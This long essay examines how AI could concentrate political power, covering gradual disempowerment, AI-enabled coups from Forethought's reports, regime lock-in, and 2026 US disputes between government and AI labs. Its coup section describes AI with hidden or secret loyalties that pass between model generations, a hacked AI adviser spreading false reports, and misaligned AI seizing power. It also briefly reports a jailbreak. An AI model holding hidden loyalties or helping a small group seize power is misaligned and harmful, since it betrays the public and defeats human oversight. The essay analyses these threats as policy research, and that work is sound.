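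That reply is strongest while automation is incomplete. If a quarter of adults had no work, the other three quarters might vote against paying for them. If three quarters had no work, they would be the majority, and many of those still employed would expect to lose their jobs too. So democratic support for the jobless could be weakest in the middle of the transition and grow later, as long as the majority's vote still decided what the government did.

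The main disagreement is about this proviso. An election changes a government only if officials, courts and soldiers carry out the result. In the past, a leader who ignored an election risked strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, so leaders have always had a motive to escape elections. AI could remove some of the obstacles to doing so. Kulveit and colleagues add that votes could lose their force even if nobody cancelled an election, since governments would risk less by ignoring them.

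### Would abundance make generosity cheap?

The second major objection is that AI could make a country so rich that it could look after everyone with a tiny share of its output. Giving every person today's average income would take all of today's output, but only 10% if the economy grew tenfold and 1% if it grew a hundredfold. At 1%, a government would gain little from abandoning its people, and a rival government that abandoned its own would gain hardly any advantage. This weakens Drago and Laine's claim that competition puts generous governments at a disadvantage.

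The calculation assumes that people's needs stay as cheap as everything else. If land and energy remained scarce, today's average income might no longer pay for a home. Drago and Laine also reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit, and that international tensions have grown even though the world is richer than ever.

Equatorial Guinea is a stronger reply than either of these. Its resource income would have paid for vaccines, clean water and basic clinics many times over, but the president's circle kept the money, and more than a tenth of the country's babies died before their first birthday.

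British women's enfranchisement is a counterexample, because powerful people shared power with a group that could not force them to. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, this was easier because the powerful had little to lose. Abundance is therefore most promising in countries where values and institutions already favour sharing. Even there, the argument from abundance is only about living standards. People who receive a generous income but have no power to defend it are in the same position as Omanis under Qaboos.

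### Would people let it happen?

Both theories can make the public seem strangely passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including the feedback that makes a problem worse but omitting the feedback that could stop it, such as protest, strikes and new political movements. People act on what they expect, so the prospect of mass unemployment could cause a political upheaval long before machines can replace most workers. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the people now threatened are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier victims of automation.

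His main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830. He admits that neither movement achieved much directly. But Acemoglu and Robinson include both in the unrest that led to the British electoral reform of 1832. The rioters could not keep the machines out, but they helped frighten the government into extending the vote, though mostly to people richer than themselves.

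Those protesters lived when the economy still needed workers and the state still needed soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think that advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Studies that Carvalho cites provide some evidence of this, finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after protests and that protests then declined. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed while a general strike would still hurt than after most jobs have gone. If the change is gradual, people may notice it too late to resist, or the first wave of job losses may alarm everyone else in time.

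Jedlička also doubts that every country would go the same way. He thinks the European Union's stronger protections for workers may help it absorb the shock, while China's government can control both the technology and the public debate about it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would force states to copy whichever system is most powerful. How quickly that happens depends on how much power a country gives up by keeping people in charge, and nobody has measured that loss.

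The two sides would expect to see different things as automation spreads:

| What to watch | If governments serve people because they need them | If votes and institutions are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Support for adults without work | Becomes less generous as more people lose their jobs | Becomes more generous once the jobless are a large share of voters |
| Spending on schools | Falls as revenue shifts from wages to AI | Continues because parents vote for it |
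| Elections | Continue, but a change of government changes policy less and less | Still change taxes, benefits and the rules for AI companies |
| Democracies and dictatorships | Both neglect their people, democracies somewhat later | Grow further apart, as Norway and Equatorial Guinea did |

Cuts in support for the jobless while most adults still had jobs would not show whether governments answer to people whose work they no longer need, because the working majority might vote for the cuts. The most informative case would be a democracy in which most adults no longer had paid work and the government no longer relied on human soldiers and officials. No such country has existed, and in every case covered by the available evidence, including the oil states, rulers still needed some of their people.

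## Could a small group seize power with AI and keep it?

Both rulers and those who want to replace them need other people's cooperation. A coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, usually one whose members already hold posts in the army or the government. Even well-placed plotters have to persuade some soldiers and officials to help and many others not to interfere. In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace these helpers, and that a few people, or even one, could then take over a country, including an established democracy.

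### Why plotters need other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants to find out why some coups succeed and others fail.

The historian Danny Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh rejects the older view of a coup as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side. Both sides want to rule the country rather than ruin it, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually surrender or flee once they start to lose. Singh also rejects another older view, that a coup is an election in which officers back the side they agree with. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that their political opinions had little to do with their choice.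 They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Suppose an officer loses 10 points for joining a failed coup, 5 for opposing a successful one, and nothing for being on the winning side. If p is the officer's estimate of the coup's chance of success, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) for joining and 5p for opposing, so the officer should join if p is above two thirds. An officer who puts the chance at 60% stays loyal and one who puts it at 70% joins, regardless of what either thinks of the government.

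Plotters can therefore win by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. If enough officers believe the bluff, they join and it comes true. The government's side can bluff too. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in 1991, they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters began to doubt that their own soldiers would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

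Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians, partly because seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Tokyo in 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided colleagues began to lean towards them. Then the emperor, whom the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and their support collapsed. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but the president answered through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Both cases still fit the idea of a coordination game, because the emperor and the crowds changed what officers expected their colleagues to do.

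The same idea helps to explain why democracies are hard to overthrow. Forethought observes that soldiers in democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Anyone plotting a coup therefore has little reason to try, because they would expect nobody to join.

### AI in place of accomplices

The report describes three ways AI could weaken this protection: institutions could deploy AI that is loyal to one leader, AI could have hidden loyalties, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

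Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, resign or tell a journalist. An AI system that puts its leader's orders first would do none of these things. Forethought thinks leaders may use the authority they already have to push for such systems, and that haste or vague rules could help them succeed. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival buys robots in a hurry, while the head of state presses for them to obey his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders.

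It would be hard to write a rule that stops robot soldiers from helping a small group seize power, because in a constitutional crisis different authorities disagree about what the law is. Engineers could train the robots to defer to the supreme court, but that would give the judges a power no court has had. Courts, like presidents, are restrained by people who can recognize an absurd order and refuse it. If a court today declared that it would also make the laws and run the government, the army would probably ignore it, but robots trained to defer completely would obey.

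A leader would not need to automate the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Singh's theory suggests that partial automation could also win over officers who would otherwise resist. If every officer knows that a fifth of the army will certainly obey the president, each may raise their estimate of the president's chances. In the example with p, a rise from 60% to 70% is enough to change an officer's choice.

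A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the public while secretly favouring one person. Researchers have built experimental models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. It also thought that hiding such a loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult. Hidden loyalties could become easier to insert and harder to discover once AI does most of the development, because few people would then see how each model was made, and outside inspectors might have weaker tools than the developer. A loyalty hidden in one generation of models could also pass to the next, so an army that inspected its systems carefully before buying them might be doing so years after the loyalty was introduced.

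A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could have better advice, hacking tools and weapons designs than everyone who might oppose it. Developers already have good reason to restrict their most dangerous models, because terrorists could misuse them. But if only the owner can use a dangerous model, the public is more exposed to misuse by the owner. The restrictions may not apply to the people at the top, since a chief executive could demand unrestricted use for productivity and a head of state could demand it for national security.

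These dangers can reinforce one another. In another Forethought scenario, set in 2030, the US government merges American AI companies' work into a single project. The project's director gradually replaces its researchers with AI that obeys only him, then has that AI make later systems secretly loyal to him. Outside inspectors find nothing because no other organisation understands the technology as well as the project does. The army deploys the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, combat robots surround the White House. The director doesn't need soldiers' support because he has already removed the people who could have stopped him.

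Forethought's routes to a coup differ in what has to be in place beforehand:

| Route | What it requires | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to automated forces | Military AI that puts one leader's orders above the law | Head of state or senior officer |
| Using hidden loyalties | Military AI that secretly favours someone outside the chain of command | Head of an AI project |
| Hacking automated forces | A large lead in hacking ability, and many military systems with the same weaknesses | Anyone with exclusive access to the best model |
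| Building a private force | AI and robots that design and make weapons without human workers | Head of an AI company or of a state |
| Staging a conventional coup with AI's help | Much better AI for strategy, persuasion or hacking than opponents have | Head of state or group of officers |

The conventional coup is closest to Singh's account. Forethought imagines an army in which most people rely on the same AI adviser, although others are available. A few plotters hack this adviser so that it tells all its users at once that the coup has broad support and has in effect already succeeded. The Turkish plotters failed partly because they could not silence other channels. An adviser that officers consult privately and already trust might be more persuasive than a television broadcast, but officers could still phone one another.

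The private force sounds the most like science fiction. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one lethal drone the size of a large beetle for each person on Earth would fit into a single large aircraft hangar. (Ten billion drones of 16 cubic centimetres each take up 160,000 cubic metres.) But the factories, power supply and raw materials would be much harder to hide than the drones. In the coup report's version, the company doesn't need to hide its factories, because it already has a huge, legal industry of general-purpose robots. Its chief executive secretly orders the robots to make weapons once the government tries to break the company up.

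### The likely plotters and the alignment problem

Forethought considers heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officers the most dangerous groups, but each lacks something that would help it seize power. The head of an AI company has the models but no army. A head of state has legal authority over the army but may not understand the technology. Military officers have weapons but normally depend on others for technology and legitimacy. Exclusive access to capable AI could make up for much of what they lack. For example, a president could ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army and whether those systems were loyal enough to rely on. A human adviser who was asked the same questions might report them.

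AI researchers call a system aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Much AI safety work aims at this, but it doesn't settle whose goals the system should pursue. If alignment succeeds, a developer can align a system with one person just as it can with the public. If alignment visibly fails, plotters are less likely to trust the system with a coup. If it fails without anyone noticing, they may go ahead, and may hold power until the AI takes it for itself.

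80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also notes that some conditions, such as an army without human soldiers, would help either misaligned AI or the humans controlling AI to seize power. However, better alignment could make a human takeover more tempting, because a plotter would have less reason to fear the AI.

### Losing whistleblowers to cost-cutting

A company can remove its human checks without planning to seize power. When it replaces researchers with AI because the AI is cheaper or faster, it also loses people who might notice wrongdoing, refuse to take part or tell the authorities. Managers may not have thought of the researchers as a safeguard.

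Suppose each person on a project independently has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a serious abuse. A report is almost certain with 1,000 people, but the chance falls to about 40% with 50 people and about 10% with ten. In reality the chances are not independent, because colleagues encourage or intimidate one another. The few people who remain may also be the most senior and the closest to the chief executive, and they may understand less of the work if AI does most of it.

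This matters even if everyone in charge is honest at the time. Forethought thinks many people would try to seize power only if they happened to get an easy opportunity. A chief executive who automates the research department for ordinary business reasons may have that opportunity five years later, or pass it to a successor. Forethought recommends, among other safeguards, that companies train their AI to report abuses, but the people who control the training might be able to undo it.

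AI could weaken the checks on governments in the same way. Governments often have legal powers they can't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could selectively enforce neglected laws against opponents and watch far more people, without passing a new law. Replacing officials with AI would be especially dangerous in bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as an electoral commission.

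80,000 Hours' interview with Hadshar opens with a scenario in which power becomes concentrated without a coup. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the best material rewards wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else believes. Resistance would be harder to organise than against a coup, because there would be no illegal order to refuse and no obvious day for mass protest.

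### How autocracies have ended

A would-be dictator must keep power as well as seize it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, recorded 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as over when a different group takes control of choosing leaders and policies, not just when one dictator leaves. Autocrats have ruled Iran since 1925, for example, but the 1979 revolution ended one regime, a monarchy, and began another under Muslim clerics.

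Dictators lasted about seven years on average before somebody removed them, and their regimes lasted about twice as long. In a typical year, about 13% of military regimes collapsed, compared with 2% of monarchies. But more than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Dictators face threats from the population and from the elites who share power with them (Svolik 2012). In Svolik's data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, about two thirds lost office by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Insiders therefore overthrew nearly half of all the dictators in the data, and AI could replace such insiders.

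A dictator also has strong personal reasons to replace the people he relies on with machines. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of dictators with few constraints from a party or a military leadership faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37% of those in regimes run by a dominant party. Such rulers seldom negotiate their departure, since even a democratic successor may punish them. Many would probably use machines to stay in power if that let them escape this risk.

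### The case for lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI could last far longer than any human regime. It assumes AGI, which here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The argument has three steps:

1. An institution can store its goals without losing any detail, by preserving whole AI minds that understand them.
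2. It can build AI systems that keep pursuing those goals.
3. If it already dominates the world economically and militarily, these systems can protect it from everyone else.

Religions and states have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But readers disagree about how an old text applies to new circumstances. A preserved AI could answer questions about cases its makers never considered. Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. These enforcers would not age, and the regime could replace any that began to drift from their original purpose or loyalty.

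Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman compare this with the ways in which past regimes have fallen:

| Past source of change | Example | What AI could do | What the regime would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | Nazi Germany's "thousand-year" empire fell after 12 years | Help one state or alliance to dominate the rest | No serious rival anywhere |
| Ageing and succession | The Soviet Union and China changed course under new leaders | Keep applying the founder's goals | AI that understands those goals correctly |
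| New ideas and technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Monitor people and control research | Willingness to give up some progress |
| Coups and revolutions | Soldiers join a revolt or let it happen | Replace human soldiers and officials | Machines that stay loyal and secure |

Longer lifespans alone would do little to help a small group keep power. The report cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most rulers lose power for reasons other than aging, so the argument that a small group could keep power depends much more on loyal enforcers and the absence of rivals.

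Lock-in would require a very low annual risk of collapse. A regime with a 13% risk of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting five years, and one with a 2% risk has an even chance of lasting 34. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk has to be about one in 1.4 million, nearly 30,000 times lower than the 2% rate for monarchies. The regime would have to remove almost every cause of failure, including those nobody has thought of. It could do this gradually, though, because a ruler who was secure for 30 years could use that time to become secure for 300.

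The weakest step is keeping the AI's goals fixed. Storing data reliably is easy. If each stored copy has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Majority voting works less well for judgement, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Forethought therefore suggests consulting AI systems with different backgrounds, and giving difficult decisions to a fresh copy with the original values. But a fresh copy knows nothing of what has happened since it was created, and whoever briefs it can influence its answer. Forethought would brief several copies differently and let them debate. An extremely cautious regime could also forbid new philosophy and technology, which would protect its goals but cause stagnation.

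The three writers are fairly certain about storage and defence but less certain about stable goals. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. However, they argue mainly that lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* goes further, arguing that several lasting changes are fairly likely within people's lifetimes, including institutions enforced by AGI and a worldwide concentration of power. Its author, MacAskill, writes in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* that he is "not very confident" these changes will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth working on. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy"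 in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

Lock-in could also protect people from dictators. Two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty that neither could later break, or citizens could build institutions that nobody could change except by voting. A dictator could use similar technology to stay in power, so the outcome would depend heavily on who held power when it became available.

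### Cautious armies and capable rivals

Armies have good reasons to refuse machines that might overthrow their own government, and officers have personal reasons not to replace themselves. Existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for whether its actions are legal. Forethought argues that an army may still feel forced to adopt autonomous weapons if a rival has faster and cheaper machines, and that leaders can dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative. This argument is convincing for autonomous weapons in general but weaker for weapons that would obey a president against a parliament, because such obedience doesn't help win a foreign war. Forethought's case is strongest where a head of state presses for that obedience and nobody has settled in advance whether the weapons should provide it.

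Rivals with comparable AI would also make some coups much harder. Hacking an army or building a private one requires a large lead, and in late 2026 three companies were close at the frontier, with open-weight models a few months behind. A second developer could help find hidden loyalties in AI systems, repair weaknesses or expose a false claim that the coup had succeeded. But it could do little against a president whose automated army was already in the streets, because it would have no soldiers. A government could also remove this protection by merging the leading projects into one.

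Foreign rivals are a bigger obstacle to keeping power than to seizing it. Someone who took over a medium-sized country would still face states with their own AI, so the lock-in argument would not apply. Forethought worries most about a coup in the country that leads in AI, because its new ruler might be able to turn that lead into control over other countries.

### The ruler's own dependence

A ruler who has replaced soldiers and officials with AI can't call on them if the AI disobeys. This risk might deter would-be dictators, but only if they understood it and took it seriously. Someone who already faces prison or death may accept it. Even if the AI eventually displaced the ruler, everyone else would still have lost their say in government.

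Other people could displace the ruler too. A dictator with human guards can set one general against another, and a plotter has to win over several of them. An army of machines that never defect could make a conspiracy among generals impossible, but it may have a single command system, built by one developer and with the same weaknesses throughout. Anyone who captured that system, perhaps an engineer or a foreign hacker, would gain the whole army at once. To prevent this, the ruler would have to divide control among several people or systems, which would also divide some of the power the machines were supposed to concentrate.

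### Abilities that have appeared since 2025

Forethought's 2025 report assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and robots that can replace soldiers and workers. It said AI would need to be far more capable than it was then to notably increase the risk of coups.

Hacking has advanced the most visibly. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release publicly. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could find and exploit weaknesses on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

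Anthropic's response came close to what Forethought had called exclusive access. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. This was a sensible way to help defenders, but it also let one private company decide who could use a powerful hacking tool and who could prepare for it. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, they will match the April model around the end of 2026. Exclusive access has therefore lasted months rather than years, although that could be enough for a well-timed attack.

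AI research is the other ability that has clearly advanced. But people still supervise the research that Claude leads at Anthropic, so a secret project there would still have to avoid human witnesses. Epoch AI's trial on its own employees' tasks showed that AI cannot fully replace other office staff either.

Machines are much further from replacing soldiers. No country has an army that can fight without human soldiers, and secretly building one with robot workers would require far better robots than today's. For now, AI is more likely to reduce the number of accomplices a plotter needs than to eliminate the need for them. A small group might use it to disable communications or spread a false report of victory, but someone would still have to persuade armed people to act on that report.

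## Do AI companies or governments hold the upper hand in 2026?

AI companies can gain political power without a coup. They can choose who gets their best models, press for laws that suit them and pay for election campaigns. In the United States they did all of this in 2026, while the government repeatedly intervened in what they could sell and to whom. In the most direct of these disputes, the government got its way within hours. The companies should have come out ahead in such disputes if owning AI already brought political power.

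### The June export controls

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for all customers.

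The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might give Fable's users the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model underneath it. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known weaknesses, which other companies' public models could find without a jailbreak, but it still obeyed. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had just filed confidentially for a stock-market listing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

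The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access to the models the next day.

Some observers suspected that the June order had a motive other than security. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, because the company would not let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. According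 to Kahn, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. Both explanations may be partly right, but it is hard to tell whether the order was regulation or retaliation because the government gave no detailed reasons.

### Was the order legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Export law also covers "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a difficulty in applying this law to Fable, whose users never receive the model. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology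 is not a release, and cloud computing is a service outside the export regime.

The rules on deemed exports exclude finished computer programs, even though engineers can work backwards from them to the source code. That weakens an argument Commerce could make for applying the rules to Fable, which is that a foreign developer might collect enough of its replies to train a copy, a practice known as distillation. The department also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but its ban applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as Britain. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

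A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the government dropped the controls a week later. An order that lasts less than three weeks can seriously damage a company before a court decides whether it was lawful.

### Voluntary measures after a compulsory one

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that looked like a victory for the industry. A May draft proposed giving the government 90 days to examine a model before its release. Trump put off the signing after objections from the industry and from the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The 30-day review is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. Just Security points out that Trump could not have created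 one without statutory authority.

The export controls gave AI companies more reason to comply with voluntary government requests. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. No published law required OpenAI to delay a general release, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products. Sam Altman announced the limited release as "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration agreed to a general release on July 8.

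In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). They promised internal controls, audits and board supervision, and in December they agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor its models' safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, and each company "aims" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the world's AI chips, did not sign.

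| Measure | Companies concerned | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| "Supply chain risk" designation, March | Anthropic | Binding on the military and its contractors; Anthropic is challenging it in court |
| Executive order, June 2 | Frontier developers | Voluntary for companies |
| Export controls, June 12 to 30 | Anthropic | Binding, on disputed grounds |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 8 | OpenAI | A request, which OpenAI accepted |
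| White House Accord, September 29 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Voluntary, although the White House has considered making it binding |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to compulsory approval. The centre is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion. The argument is convincing for the release of new models, where a refusal could cost a company weeks of sales. It is weaker for the accord, because a company can form a team and hire an auditor without changing anything it sells.

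### What companies still decide

A government can block the release of an AI model, but the company decides whether to develop one in the first place. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the members of Project Glasswing, and no published rule required a government official to approve the list. A private company was therefore deciding who received a form of security that people normally expect the state to provide.

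Companies can also keep a model entirely to themselves. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Caution is a good reason to withhold a model, but doing so would leave customers and competitors with none of its benefits.

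The June executive order may do little about such models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a group led by the National Security Agency had to design a system in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. A model that its developer never plans to release has no release date to set that period. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it covers internal use. Export controls can reach further, and in June they affected Anthropic's foreign employees, but officials can apply them only to models they know exist.

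The companies also have some power to refuse a government's demands. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and accepted the loss of its government business. But the Pentagon still had a supplier, because OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government punished Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. When developers compete, a government can turn to another if one refuses on principle.

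### Election spending

The industry's largest political investment was in super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, which, according to WYSU (2026), opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate national protections. Both sides accept some rules, and they disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Their main dispute is over the fate of state laws, according to an article posted by the Office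 of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side got a clear return on its money.

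The general election in November went badly for the industry. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

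Larger figures for the AI industry's losses include cryptocurrency money. AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent $250 million, and by November 4 their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Cryptocurrency groups provided about $170 million of that total. They spent $58.6 million on three of their defeats, by White's (2026) calculation in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

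The AI groups also took few risks in November. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to figures from The Intercept in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The results show that the money bought little, but they are a poor test of how much it could buy. A Democratic wave would have defeated many of the Republicans in any case, and the sums are tiny for this industry. Anthropic's revenue in the spring was running at about $82 million a day, slightly more than all AI super PACs spent on Congress in the whole campaign.

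Candidates have learned that they can use the AI industry's campaign money against the people it supports. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He attacked the super PACs in his state senate campaign and won, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports. An unpopular industry has trouble turning money into seats as long as votes decide who writes the laws. Lobbying the executive has worked better so far. The industry's objections helped cut the review period by two thirds in less than two weeks.

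### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Dario Amodei proposed a law for frontier AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block a dangerous training run. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

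Sacks, who was again advising Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has bent rules to its own advantage. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking it through "fear-mongering".

The charge has some economic logic. Suppose testing and inspections cost every frontier developer $100 million a year. That would be about 0.3% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion, but 20% for a newcomer that takes in $500 million. The established companies might gladly pay it to keep newcomers out. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, which could be a sign of a cartel or of shared concern about the same danger.

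The waiting period fits the charge less well, because it would fall hardest on whichever company had the strongest model. The best open-weight model, from China, trailed the closed ones by 93 days in December, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of that lead each time it applied, unless Chinese developers waited too. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to propose this. Inspectors and a veto over training would also let the government see internal models, which it currently cannot do.

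Who would gain power under the plan depends on details such as who appoints the evaluators and whether a company can appeal. If the president's appointees decided alone, the executive would gain a much greater power than the one it used in June, because it could stop a model before it existed. A law with published criteria and quick access to a court would limit both the executive and the companies. Anthropic asked for such a process in its June statement. It had an obvious interest in one by then, as does any other company that might face similar action.

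### China

In China, the government more clearly holds the upper hand. It decides which AI products its citizens may use and what content they may produce, according to the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) says the government treats AI as a strategic industry, as infrastructure under security rules and as a publisher of content. A Chinese developer can therefore become rich and technically strong without gaining much independence. But China's leading companies also release open-weight models, and once foreigners have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor Beijing can take them back. Washington was able to withdraw Fable in an evening only because every copy ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented.

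### What experts expected

A year of disputes in one country is weak evidence about where power will end up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before most of the disputes, and 214 experts completed all three.

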